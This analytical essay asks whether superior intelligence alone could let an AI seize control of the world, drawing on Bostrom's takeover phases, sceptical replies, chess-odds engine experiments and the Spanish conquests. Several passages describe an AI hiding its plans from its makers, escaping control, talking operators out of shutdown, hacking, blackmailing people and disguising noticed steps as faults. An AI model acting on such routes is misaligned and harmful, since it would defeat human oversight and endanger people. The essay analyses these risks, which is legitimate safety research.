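# Whether superior intelligence is enough for an AI to seize control of the world

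## What an AI would need in order to seize control of the world

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which an artificial intelligence (AI), or a group of them, gains control of the world against human wishes, whether or not people survive. Much of the writing on the subject is about whether an AI much smarter than its makers would share their aims. Whether it could take control is a separate question. An AI whose aims conflicted with human ones would start out as software on computers that people own, supply with power and can switch off. Some researchers hold that superior intelligence would be enough for it to take control of the world from there. Others answer that control also requires materials, time, people's trust and many steps that nobody notices, and that intelligence cannot replace these.

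### Terms and outcomes

A superintelligence is an AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. The size of its lead matters, but this definition leaves it open. A system that narrowly beat the best specialist in each field would qualify, though Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that a superintelligence might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. An AI is misaligned if its aims conflict with those of the people it should serve, even if it is not hostile to them. Rendall and colleagues worry mainly about an AI that harms people as a by-product, for instance by using up resources they need.

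*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes the risk of AI takeover as the risk that an advanced AI is both misaligned with humanity and able to overpower it. It lists takeover by the humans who control the superintelligence as a separate danger. One can study whether an AI could overpower humanity without settling how likely misalignment is.

The ability to seize control of the world is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It means a lead, in technology or otherwise, large enough to achieve complete world domination. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that this depends on circumstances, since a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating the world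 may also be much harder than destroying it, because a ruler has to withstand later attacks.

Warnings about AI often treat three outcomes as one, though each needs different evidence: serious damage, loss of human control, and extinction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median AI expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. That figure includes accidents and deliberate misuse by people. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period at 1% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Neither forecast measures the chance that people lose control to AI. People could permanently lose control of the world without anyone dying, and an AI could cause extinction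 without taking control if it destroyed its own hardware along with humanity.

### The sufficiency claim

The sufficiency claim holds that for almost any starting position, including confinement to a closely watched machine with only a text channel to the outside, there is some physically possible lead in intelligence with which an AI would probably take over the world. If the size of the lead is left open, no failed attempt counts against the claim, because a defender can always reply that the AI was not smart enough. Testing the claim requires fixing both the lead and the starting position.

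The claim that superior intelligence is enough for an AI to seize control of the world is easy to confuse with two weaker claims. The first is that intelligence helps, so the smarter of two AIs in the same position has the better chance. Hardly anyone disputes this. The second is that intelligence is enough when combined with resources that people have already granted, such as data centres, bank accounts, network access, or the authority to give orders to staff. An AI that took over after a government put it in charge of weapons factories would confirm this second claim, but would not show that intelligence alone is enough. If intelligence is enough from almost any starting position, restricting what an AI can access only delays a takeover, but if the AI depends heavily on granted resources, people can influence the outcome by deciding what to grant.

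Bostrom's book comes close to claiming that superior intelligence is enough. In a passage reproduced in Productivity Readers' *Superintelligence* (2020), he draws a conclusion about what a superintelligence would do "without knowing anything about the detailed means" it would adopt. He attaches two conditions, that it has no intellectual peers and that people have not arranged effective safety measures in advance. More bluntly, Rendall and colleagues compare people who expect to keep control of a determined superintelligence to small children who expect to control an adult, and they say the only chance to stop it is before it reaches that level.

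### Bostrom's superpowers and phases

Bostrom does offer a route. Katja Grace's reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, *Superintelligence 8*, lists six "superpowers" that would matter most to an AI that wants control:

- intelligence amplification, to improve its own mind
- strategizing, to reach distant goals and overcome opposition
- social manipulation, to win support and talk its way out of confinement
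- hacking, to steal hardware, money and infrastructure
- technology research, to create weapons and surveillance
- economic productivity, to earn the money that the rest requires

A skill counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation, so an AI with the hacking superpower can out-hack every security team and every other AI on Earth together. On that definition, the later steps look much less surprising, and the main question is whether an AI could acquire such skills at all. Bostrom argues that one superpower can lead to others. For example, an AI that excels at AI research might build itself the social skills it lacks.

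The scenario then runs through four phases. Before criticality, researchers build a "seed AI" that becomes more and more useful for improving itself. In the recursive self-improvement phase, the AI takes over most of that work. Each better version designs the next, so capability rises steeply (an "intelligence explosion"), and the AI may also gain any superpowers it lacks. During covert preparation, it works out a robust long-term plan, behaves as its makers hope, and escapes from their control if it needs to. In the last phase, overt implementation, it no longer has to hide and carries out the plan, perhaps starting by killing people to remove opposition.

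The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review quoted by Grace, disputed that a large gain in intelligence brings a matching gain in power. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their dominance over other animals. Davis replied that the much larger increase before humans had no such effect, and asked whether a supercomputer might be to people what an elephant is to a mouse. A participant in the same reading group suggested that human power may come less from general intelligence than from better ways of storing and passing on knowledge. This supports the sceptics less than it seems to, because copies of an AI can share what they learn far faster than people can.

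### Early sceptical replies

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave an early rebuttal of the idea that superior intelligence would be enough in an October talk, published on his site Idle Words as *Superintelligence* (2016). He argued that Stephen Hawking could not get an unwilling cat into a carrier however well he understood cats, and that an AI on a server would likewise depend on persuading others to do things. Einstein had working arms, but he would have had to force the cat in, and his intellect would not have helped with that. Australian troops with machine guns failed in the 1930s to cull a population of emus, which scattered. Cegłowski also argued that Intel's best chip designers, alone on a desert island, would need centuries to make another microchip, because making one takes a whole civilisation.

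The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group long concerned with AI takeover, replied to him in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). MIRI argued that a body matters little, because an AI with an internet connection could trade shares, hire freelancers, telephone people, rent computers and copy its own code. It also argued that people are easier to steer than cats, since an AI could persuade, pay or blackmail them through text alone. In reply to the emu example, it argued that repeated encounters favour the smarter side, and noted that people once fought rats with clubs but now use traps, poison and birth control.

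The reply to the argument about Hawking's cat is strong, because remote work, online payment and rented computing make the comparison with a man who cannot leave his chair look dated. The reply about rats is weaker than it looks, because it assumes that the smarter side survives its early failures and can try again. People survived centuries of losing to rats, but an AI whose first attempt fails in public may not get a second. MIRI answered the desert island argument by comparing a server farm to whole villages of Einsteins who pool every insight. This addresses the objection about lone geniuses, but does not explain how the AI would get a chip factory.

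Other objections hold that more thinking brings diminishing returns. Kevin Kelly's 2017 WIRED essay, *The AI Cargo Cult*, called superhuman AI a myth, and sceptics of this kind often argue that past some point a mind is short of facts rather than brainpower. Cegłowski made a version of the argument when he noted that observing the real world takes seconds or longer, however fast the observer thinks. Planning also shows diminishing returns. If every step of a plan offers b options and a planner can examine C sequences of steps, exhaustive search reaches a depth of about log C / log b. With ten options per step, a machine a million times faster can search only six steps further. Real planners don't search exhaustively, however. They quickly discard most options, and judging well which to discard is a large part of intelligence. The formula therefore limits the gains from raw speed more than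 the gains from intelligence, while the shortage of facts is harder to overcome.

The argument from computational complexity is that there is a hard limit to what intelligence can achieve, not only diminishing returns. A large class of problems, including many in scheduling and routing, are NP-hard, which means roughly that nobody knows a method guaranteed to solve every case exactly without the work growing extremely fast as the problem gets larger. If the work doubles with each added item, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items. Running the world involves countless problems of this type, so, according to the argument, no physically possible mind could be clever enough to seize it.

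Alexander Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), uses a parody to rebut the argument that NP-hard problems would prevent an AI takeover. In 1940 it seemed possible that Hitler would win, and nobody would have taken comfort from the thought that he needed to solve NP-hard problems to supply an army in North America. Armies can get by on supply plans that are good but not optimal, and their opponents face the same mathematics. The parody works as a refutation, but it gives much less support to the claim that superior intelligence is enough. Hitler had ordinary human intelligence and commanded an industrial state with millions of soldiers, whereas an AI on a server would start with few resources. Turner saw no present danger of takeover in 2022, but did not think it ridiculous that a mind up to a million times faster than a brain, with copies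 on thousands of machines, could manage it.

### Four requirements and four kinds of leverage

The part of the sceptical case that survives is that an AI would need materials, time and trust, which thought alone does not produce. Chips, laboratories, weapons and electricity all depend on long supply chains, and Rendall and colleagues report the sceptics' view that even the most brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and production. Factories take years to build, and cells grow at their own pace. An AI would also need people's trust, since people decide who may place an order, enter a building or command a unit. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have since built a broader theory on the difference between capability and power.

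The last requirement is secrecy, and a simple calculation supports the sceptics. A plan of twenty independent steps, each with a 90% chance of going unnoticed, has only about a 12% chance of staying hidden throughout. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, reject the argument from many necessary steps because AI already does harm and grows more dangerous as it becomes more sophisticated. Their reply addresses damage, but the objection is about takeover. A better answer is that a capable planner chooses steps with more than a 90% chance of going unnoticed, prepares several routes at once, and makes any step that is noticed look like a fault or a human crime.

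Pessimists expect an AI to meet the four requirements through leverage, meaning ways of turning a small starting position into large effects. They rely mainly on four kinds:

- Hacking gives access to computers and money without anyone's consent. Rendall and colleagues add that an AI could break into critical systems or steal sensitive information to gain bargaining power.
- Persuasion supplies trust. An AI might talk its operators out of switching it off, or, in a scenario from the researcher Lukas Gloor that Rendall and colleagues quote, send its source code to foreign governments with a promise of world domination.
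- Money buys materials and labour from sellers who need not know who the customer is.
- Automated industry, in which robots build factories and more robots, would in time free the AI from human workers altogether.

Hacking requires networks, persuasion requires listeners, money requires markets that accept it, and the first robots have to come from human factories. All four depend on systems that people have built and, at first, still run. How much an AI could gain from them before anyone stopped it is an empirical question.

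### How far apart informed people stood in autumn 2026

The disagreement became front-page news in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed. He personally put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and added that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that concern generally rose with seniority, according to Constantin's *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (2026).

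Others have given figures in the same range. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) cites extinction estimates of 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, and up to 20% from Elon Musk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, a less specific outcome than extinction. Paul Christiano, a veteran alignment researcher, expected people to permanently lose control of any superintelligence built without more robust alignment, and wrote that most people could then die. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) presents this as a shift, since Christiano had long believed that AI would take off fairly gradually and that people could make it safe.

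On the other side, a senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop", and President Trump said he had no concerns about extinction, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told readers not to worry about extinction by 2030. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, told Forlini (2026) in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He blamed leaky test environments for that summer's incidents, in which AI agents broke into outside systems, and said the incidents were entirely preventable. Between these positions, the newsletter Interconnects expected moderate disasters but not extinction. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a critical review of a book by two prominent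 pessimists, granted that a superintelligence could probably kill us but objected to other parts of their case.

These people were answering different questions. Hubinger's figure combines the chance that someone builds a superintelligence within ten years, the chance that it is misaligned, and the chance that it then succeeds. LeCun's remarks about preventable incidents concern whether engineers can keep AI contained, not what an uncontained superintelligence could do. Even Hubinger, who gave the strongest warning, did not explain how a future system would wipe people out, and he called the risk from existing models low, according to the BBC News report excerpted in The Overspill (2026).

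## Chess engines that start with fewer pieces

Chess is useful for comparing intelligence with resources because the two can vary separately. A strong player can give a weaker one "odds" by starting without a knight, a rook or a queen. An experimenter can therefore hold the gap in skill constant, change the gap in material, and see how much skill can make up for missing pieces. Testing whether superior intelligence is enough requires this kind of comparison.

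Chess also has a scale of skill, the Elo rating. A player rated D points below an opponent should score on average 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)) points a game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A player 400 points behind can expect about one point in eleven games. Masters are rated around 2200, grandmasters generally 2500 or more, and the best engines around 3500.

### An amateur against Stockfish

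In June 2023 the blogger titotal, rated about 1100, played Stockfish 14, rated about 3549, to find out how much extra material an amateur needs to beat a superhuman engine (titotal, 2023, *When do brains beat brawn in chess*). With equal material, the Elo formula predicts that titotal would score one point in 1.3 million games. When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. Stockfish won about half the games without its two bishops and nearly all of them without a rook. In the rook games, titotal needed some 20 games to get a draw and about 30 more to get a win. Stockfish won every game in which it lacked only a knight.

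The amateur tried to avoid blunders and exchange pieces at every chance. By the usual count (queen 9, rook 5, bishop or knight 3, pawn 1), a player given queen odds starts with 39 points against the engine's 30, a lead of 30%. Once the players have exchanged all their bishops and knights, the count is 27 to 18, a lead of 50%, and the engine has fewer pieces left to set traps with. An extra rook helped less than its point value suggests, because rooks usually stay in the corner until late in the game and the amateur had to survive the opening on almost equal terms.

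The experiment responded to a comparison by Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had likened humanity's fight against a superhuman AI to an amateur's chess game against a grandmaster, which the amateur will lose regardless of the details. titotal answered that an amateur with an extra queen can win, and concluded that some imbalances of resources are too great for any intelligence to overcome. The post does not estimate what advantage over an AI would be equivalent to an extra queen.

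### Engines trained for a handicap

Stockfish turned out to be a weak opponent in handicap games. Volunteers working with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learned chess by playing against itself, have since built versions for these games, which anyone can challenge on the website Lichess. In March 2024, an early version with an ordinary Leela network played the grandmaster David Navara while starting without one of its knights, and won two games, drew two and lost six. The developers then trained a new network on knight-odds games against an engine that imitates strong human play. Marcogio9 (2024) reported in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* that the new network beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman by 14 wins to two, with two draws, when he had 15 minutes a game plus ten seconds a move.

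In December 2024 the specialised network played Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost the same as Navara's. It won six games, drew seven and lost one, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). The handicap and the human players' ratings were about the same in both matches, so most of the improvement probably came from the engine.

People did better with more time to think. Joel Benjamin, a former US champion, played eight knight-odds games against Leela in January 2025, with an hour per game plus 30 seconds a move. He won two, lost one and drew five, according to Blass in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*. In the same discussion, Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the bots on his home computers, reported that the world number two, Fabiano Caruana, lost 8.5 to 0.5 with the same handicap at blitz speed (three minutes plus two seconds a move).

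Grandmasters still lost fast games when the handicap was larger. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Kaufman reported that Hikaru Nakamura lost a blitz match 9.5 to 4.5 to an engine playing without a rook, although he had expected the missing rook to make more of a difference. In July 2025 Leela played four games without its queen against Jaan Ehlvest, a former world number five, at three minutes each. It won three, according to a message that Restrepo reproduces in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*. Ehlvest blamed his result on moving too quickly.

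The most demanding slow test took place in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025. Seventeen players, rated from about 1900 to 2463, faced an engine that started without a rook. They had 90 minutes a game plus 30 seconds a move, and could win prize money for wins and draws. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that the engine won 18 of the 31 games, drew eight and lost five. Even with an extra rook, humans won only when they played almost perfectly. Every human winner had an accuracy score of at least 97%, as calculated with Stockfish, and some players lost with scores of 90% to 92%.

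In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to win a 30-game blitz match against Leela, with Leela starting without its queen and the human without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) records that several grandmasters and nine International Masters (the title below grandmaster) failed at three minutes plus one second a move. Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating exceeds 2700, won 20 to 14 after losing on his first day.

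Casual online games probably overstate the engine's strength more than these events do. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of Lichess games, suggests that people who start winning tend to stop or choose a smaller advantage, while people who keep losing carry on out of curiosity. Leela also moves almost instantly, and its opponents may match its pace when they don't need to.

### Why an engine that expects perfect replies plays badly

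Engines choose a move by exploring a tree of possible continuations. Leela's usual search method keeps returning to the moves that have worked out best for the side making them. The longer it searches, the closer the opponent's predicted replies come to perfect play. This is sensible in an even game, but when the engine is a queen down, every move loses against perfect replies, so the search gives it little reason to prefer a difficult position to a simple one. It may even allow the exchanges its opponent wants.

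Suppose, with invented numbers, that a quiet move gives the engine an expected 0.05 points, while a sharp move loses to only one reply. If a human finds that reply 70% of the time, and the engine averages half a point when the human misses it, the sharp move is worth 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 points. An engine that assumes perfect replies values the sharp move at zero and plays the quiet one.

In *Search-contempt*, Joshi (2025) found that more search helped an engine only up to a point in queen-odds games against a fixed opponent. With ordinary search, the engine won 23% of games when it examined 100 positions per move, 35% at 800, and only 25% at 20,000.

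Joshi's alternative searches normally for the engine's own moves but stops refining the opponent's replies after a set number of visits. It then samples those replies in the proportions reached by that point. If six of the first ten visits went to the right reply and four to a mistake, the engine keeps assuming a mistake four times in ten, however far ahead it looks. With this method, the win rate rose as the engine searched more positions, from 37% at 100 to 58% at 800 and 82% at 20,000. Joshi reports a gain of about 150 rating points against people online.

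Ordinary Leela networks were also unfamiliar with handicap positions. They had learned from games with full sets of pieces, and according to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), they played especially badly without bishops, as if the bishops were still there. Training on handicap games helped with this and also taught the network which positions people find hard, so the new network's success does not show how much each change contributed. Joshi's figures do suggest that the treatment of human error matters a good deal.

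One reviewer of titotal's post concluded that Leela had "severely undermined" its main empirical result. That criticism is fair for games in which the engine starts without a queen. Stockfish could not detect that its opponent was an amateur and adapt, whereas a superintelligence presumably would. The post's more general conclusion still holds, because even Leela needs its opponent to make mistakes. Kaufman says that when Leela starts without a queen, the human usually has to make a fairly obvious blunder to lose.

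### The exchange rate between skill and material

The ratings at which matches become even show roughly how large a rating gap each piece offsets. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates from the Jerusalem results that a fair opponent in slow games is rated about 2600 if the engine lacks a knight and about 2400 if it lacks a rook. If a top engine is rated 3550, a knight offsets a gap of about 950 points and a rook about 1,150.

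The rating at which a human would break even at queen odds is less certain. Leela Chess Zero values a queen at six points more than a knight and each point at roughly 70 Elo, which would put the fair opponent 420 points lower than at knight odds, at about 2180. A second estimate starts from blitz, where a human needs to be close to International Master strength, or about 2400, to break even at queen odds. At rook odds, the engine performed about 600 points worse in slow games than in blitz. If the same gap holds at queen odds, the fair opponent in slow games is rated about 1800.

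| Engine starts without | Fair human opponent, slow games | Rating gap | Human's expected score at that gap with equal material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 2600 | 950 | 1 point in 240 games |
| Rook | 2400 | 1,150 | 1 point in 750 games |
| Queen | 1800 to 2200 | 1,350 to 1,750 | 1 point in 2,400 to 24,000 games |

These figures are approximate, partly because engines earn their ratings mostly against other engines. A piece's value in rating points also depends on the players' skill. In a passage that titotal quotes, Kaufman estimated that a knight is worth about 1,000 points when the weaker player is an International Master, about 600 when a 2400 player faces an 1800 player, and perhaps 50 among average eight-year-olds. Weak players lose pieces so often that one more or less hardly matters. If the same is true outside chess, humanity's lead in soldiers, factories and money would help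 less the more clumsily people used it.

Time limits also affect how much material an engine can give up and still win. Whittington, in *Queen for Knight challenge*, objected that fast games prove little because blunders come too easily, and Kaufman agreed that the bots would rate several hundred points lower in long games. This effect is useful evidence about takeover, not a flaw in the matches. Leela moves within a second or two at any time control, so the clock mostly affects the human. An AI would gain a considerable advantage if it could force people to respond within minutes, but it would lose much of that advantage if defenders could halt everything and think for a month.

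### How far the board resembles the world

In chess, superior intelligence is not enough to win at extreme handicaps. A comment on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* describes a player who had completed perhaps 15 normal games in their life but had read some chess books. They beat Leela within about ten attempts when it played without its bishops and knights. No possible engine with only a king and a few pawns could beat a careful player. The newer engines showed that skill still helps in worse positions than nearly everyone had thought. We can't learn from chess whether an AI on a closely watched server would face a handicap comparable to a missing knight or to having almost no pieces.

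Hidden information in the real world mostly helps the AI. A chess player sees every piece and knows that the game has begun, whereas people might not notice a misaligned AI until it had improved its position. The AI could also wait before acting, while Leela has to play from the position it is given. Material is also less fixed outside chess, because people can be bribed to change sides. titotal grants that secrets, new technology and betrayal all favour the more intelligent side.

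Other differences favour people. Leela has the exact rules of chess and can calculate the result of any sequence of moves, but an AI's model of the world would contain errors that it could find only by acting. This is part of the wider objection that the physical world is not a chessboard. People could also switch an AI off at first, which Leela's opponents cannot do. The handicap bots had played more than a million games by December 2025 and could play again after each loss, whereas an AI that people catch at its first attempt may not get a second.

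The ban on computer help may be the most important difference. Kaufman refused prizes to anyone he suspected of using an engine. An ordinary engine with an extra knight would be a very hard opponent for Leela, and Joshi notes that moves chosen to exploit weak players can be objectively bad. Real defenders could consult their own AI systems, and titotal suggests that a less intelligent AI that cooperates with people might defeat a more intelligent one that does not. This would require the defenders' systems to be trustworthy and not join the other side.

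With many defenders, more people might notice something odd, and one person's blunder doesn't necessarily lose the game. But an attacker can look for the most careless defender, and governments or companies that distrust each other may not share what they see.

Catching one weak AI would not end the contest either, because developers would build others. The analysis of Lichess games argues that when an AI fails at the work people want from it, they will keep making it cleverer and giving it more tools, even as it looks more capable of escaping. The next attempt would then be like a game against a stronger engine with more pieces, and each attempt adds to the overall risk. People can also learn between attempts. Xiong recovered from a losing first day, and another strong player needed about 70 games against an engine that started without its queen to get above an even score. But people could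 not safely learn this way against an AI that was able to take control, because even one loss would be disastrous.

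## The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru

In the early sixteenth century, small Spanish forces brought down the two largest empires in the Americas, helped by local people who changed sides. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and the Aztec capital fell in 1521. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 men and captured its ruler that November. Both empires had millions of subjects. Writers on AI takeover cite these conquests because they suggest that newcomers with few resources can win through knowledge and skill.

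### Kokotajlo's argument

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, set out the comparison in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020). He added a third conqueror, Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. Kokotajlo was arguing against the view that an AI would have to be stronger than the rest of the world combined before it could take over. He thinks four features of the conquests carry over to AI:

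- **Few resources.** The conquerors had a minute share of the world's wealth and soldiers, and their home countries sent only limited help.
- **A modest lead.** Their technology and cunning were better than their opponents', but not overwhelmingly so. An AI might likewise need only better software for drones, hacking and propaganda, and no new physical inventions.
- **Little prior knowledge.** Cortés knew Mexico mainly from rumours and learned as he went, as an AI could.
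- **Disunity.** Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force that came to arrest him, and Pizarro's side fought a civil war. AIs that compete with each other might still take over.

In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described conquest as a diplomatic process of convincing people to obey. The conqueror doesn't need to defeat everyone at once, because each victory brings allies for the next battle. A participant in the discussion compared this to an epidemic. Suppose each success multiplies a force by a factor r. The force dwindles if r is below 1, but if r is above 1 it grows until it runs out of people to recruit, and its starting size matters little. With r = 2, a force of 500 passes 100,000 after eight successes. A modest advantage can therefore have enormous effects, but only if enough local people are willing to join the newcomer.

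### Mexico

Cortés had sailed against the orders of the governor of Cuba and faced probable execution if he withdrew, according to HistoryNet. On his way inland he fought the Tlaxcalans, an independent people hostile to the Aztecs, and they then became his most important allies. In Tenochtitlan, an island city of more than 200,000 people, he took the emperor Moctezuma hostage and ruled through him for some months.

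In 1520 the governor sent a force twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him. Cortés defeated it and took the survivors into his own army. The people of Tenochtitlan then rose against the Spaniards, who lost 800 to 1,200 men killed, drowned or captured as they fled by night. That was more Spaniards than Cortés had landed with, and without the men sent to arrest him, his campaign would probably have ended there.

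Cortés returned to Tenochtitlan in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards, 16 cannons and 13 boats. Kokotajlo estimates that he also had between 80,000 and 200,000 indigenous allies. In *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán*, a 2021 article for Oxford University Press, the historian Matthew Restall argues that Spaniards made up less than 1% of the besiegers. Many of the others were the Aztecs' own subjects, and they made their own decisions. When the defenders captured and executed 68 Spaniards in late June, tens of thousands of allies went home. They came back in July, once the defenders were retreating. After the city fell, the cities of Tlaxcala and Tetzcoco were better placed than the Spaniards to dominate the region, and Restall dates the end of the conquest to 1547.

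### Peru

The Incas were themselves a small minority, with about 100,000 ethnic Incas ruling an empire of eight to ten million people, according to *Conquest of the Incas* (Lakeman, 2025). When Pizarro arrived, Atahualpa had just defeated his half-brother Huáscar in a three-year civil war. Atahualpa agreed to meet the Spaniards, who had promised peace. On 16 November 1532, in Cajamarca, the 168 Spaniards captured him in an ambush and massacred his guards (*The Spanish Conquest*, Brown University). Pizarro gave orders through Atahualpa for months, then killed him and ruled through another Inca, Manco.

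Several peoples welcomed the Spaniards. Bravo Guerreira (2003), in *Sometidos al Cuzco y aliados de España*, collects testimony about the Cañari and the Chachapoya, northern peoples who had suffered Atahualpa's reprisals during the civil war. One Spanish captain had 3,000 allied warriors for a campaign in the north-east. When Manco escaped and called for a general revolt in 1536, the Chachapoya chief Guamán captured Manco's envoy and executed the envoy's party.

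Manco besieged Cuzco, the old capital, with between 100,000 and 200,000 warriors. According to HistoryNet, the city held 196 Spaniards and some 500 indigenous allies, so the attackers outnumbered the defenders by at least 140 to one. The defenders survived, and the number of allies later grew to more than 4,000, partly because two of Manco's brothers changed sides. Manco's forces destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements elsewhere, but he could not retake Cuzco and eventually withdrew. The Spaniards did not fully control the region until 1572.

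### Weapons, disease and experience

The siege of Cuzco is the best evidence that technology mattered a great deal, because the Spaniards initially had few allies there. By HistoryNet's count, the early fighting killed 2,000 to 4,000 of Manco's men and about 35 Spaniards. These figures probably overstate the Spaniards' success, since nobody recorded how many of their allies died and the veterans who described the war had reasons to exaggerate. Guns contributed little. Pizarro had only a dozen, and Diamond (1997) considers steel weapons and armour far more important. Horses mattered too, and to counter them the Incas dug pits, flooded fields and threw weighted cords that bound the animals' legs.

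Kokotajlo probably understated this lead. In the comments on the Alignment Forum's copy of *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, a reader quoted a military historian who put armies in the Americas thousands of years behind those of Eurasia in military technology. On this account, a Roman legion would have had many of the Spaniards' advantages if it could have crossed the ocean. The historian also described Portuguese warships as practically unbeatable in the Indian Ocean, which weakens Afonso as a precedent too. Kokotajlo agreed that technology was the main factor, but still doubted that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training could have conquered Mexico.

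Matthew Barnett objected in the same discussion that disease was the main reason the conquests succeeded. If an epidemic kills 90% of a population, he argued, the chain of command collapses, and the conquest shows only that outsiders can take over a society in disarray. Kokotajlo thought that closer to half the population died during the conquest. Even that may be too high for Mexico. *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico* (Acuna-Soto, Stahle et al., 2002) estimates that the first smallpox epidemic killed five to eight million people, which would be between a fifth and a third of a population of 25 million. Epidemics that began in 1545 and 1576, long after Tenochtitlan had fallen, killed another 7 to 17 million.

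The timing also counts against disease as the main cause in Mexico. Smallpox came with the force sent to arrest Cortés and took five months to reach the capital, according to *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention*. By then Cortés had captured Moctezuma and allied himself with Tlaxcala. The epidemic still helped him by killing Moctezuma's successor Cuitláhuac and weakening the city before the siege. Historians disagree about how much it helped. Francis Brooks called the outbreak mild, but McCaa (1994) contested this in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe*.

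The evidence about disease is thinner for Peru. Historians have usually blamed smallpox for the death of the emperor Huayna Capac, which set off the civil war, but *Why Blame Smallpox?* (McCaa, Nimlos and Hampe Martínez, 2013) questions that diagnosis. CIDRAP's *Telltale DNA* reports that DNA has since provided the first direct evidence that the Spaniards brought smallpox to the Incas, though this does not establish what killed the emperor. Kokotajlo at first accepted that his conclusion might hold only "in times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew the caveat after reading several histories. He had good reason to withdraw it for disease, but less reason for political disruption, since Pizarro arrived at the end of a civil war and Cortés found an empire full of resentful subjects.

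None of these causes is superior intelligence. A contributor to an Understanding AI discussion pointed out that Europeans were no smarter than the people they conquered, and that without their tools they would have needed decades to make guns or other metal goods. Kokotajlo doesn't claim they were smarter, and he attributes their cunning to experience. Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands and parts of the Caribbean, and Pizarro could copy what Cortés had done. Moctezuma and Atahualpa had never dealt with people who would kidnap a ruler during a friendly visit.

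Kokotajlo contrasts these conquests with Japan in the 1850s. The Japanese government followed foreign affairs through Dutch and Chinese visitors, knew in advance that an American fleet was coming, and kept its ruler away from the negotiations. Japan modernised and stayed independent, although he thinks its unity may have mattered more than its knowledge.

The conquests apply to AI only if intelligence can replace experience, as Kokotajlo suggests it might. This is partly plausible, since an AI can read every surviving account of a conquest and practise on simulated opponents. But the Spaniards had learned from decades of real expeditions, including failed ones, and reading and simulation may be a poor substitute. The defenders can also read the same histories.

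### An AI among rival human factions

The conquests are relevant to AI mostly because of the alliances. The people of Mexico and Peru were not united against the Spanish, whereas discussions of AI takeover often picture all of humanity on one side and machines on the other. Kokotajlo suggests imagining a war between two groups of people, one of which has AI advisers. The advised side wins, and by the end the advisers are its real rulers, with obedient humans to put down any revolt. In such a case the AI would need to help one government, company or movement that feared a rival more than it feared the AI, and to gain access and authority in return. It would not need to defeat humanity.

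The Tlaxcalans had good reason to accept a bargain of this kind, because the Aztecs were a threat they knew, while the Spaniards were few and useful. In *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, a review of eight recent histories, Dyck (2024) reports that Restall now considers even the phrase "native allies" too centred on the Spaniards, because local leaders often initiated the alliances. The Spaniards also treated Tlaxcala better than its neighbours after the conquest. But the Tlaxcalans could not foresee that ships would keep bringing Spaniards for decades while epidemics killed much of the local population. The alliances made sense for each ally in 1521, but they helped to put all of them under Spanish rule.

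One can therefore read the conquests as a warning that a weak newcomer can win by exploiting divisions among the people already there. Governments and AI companies are divided, and a government that feared falling behind might give its AI more control than it otherwise would. Researchers have begun to run controlled trials to test how readily an AI could win people over.

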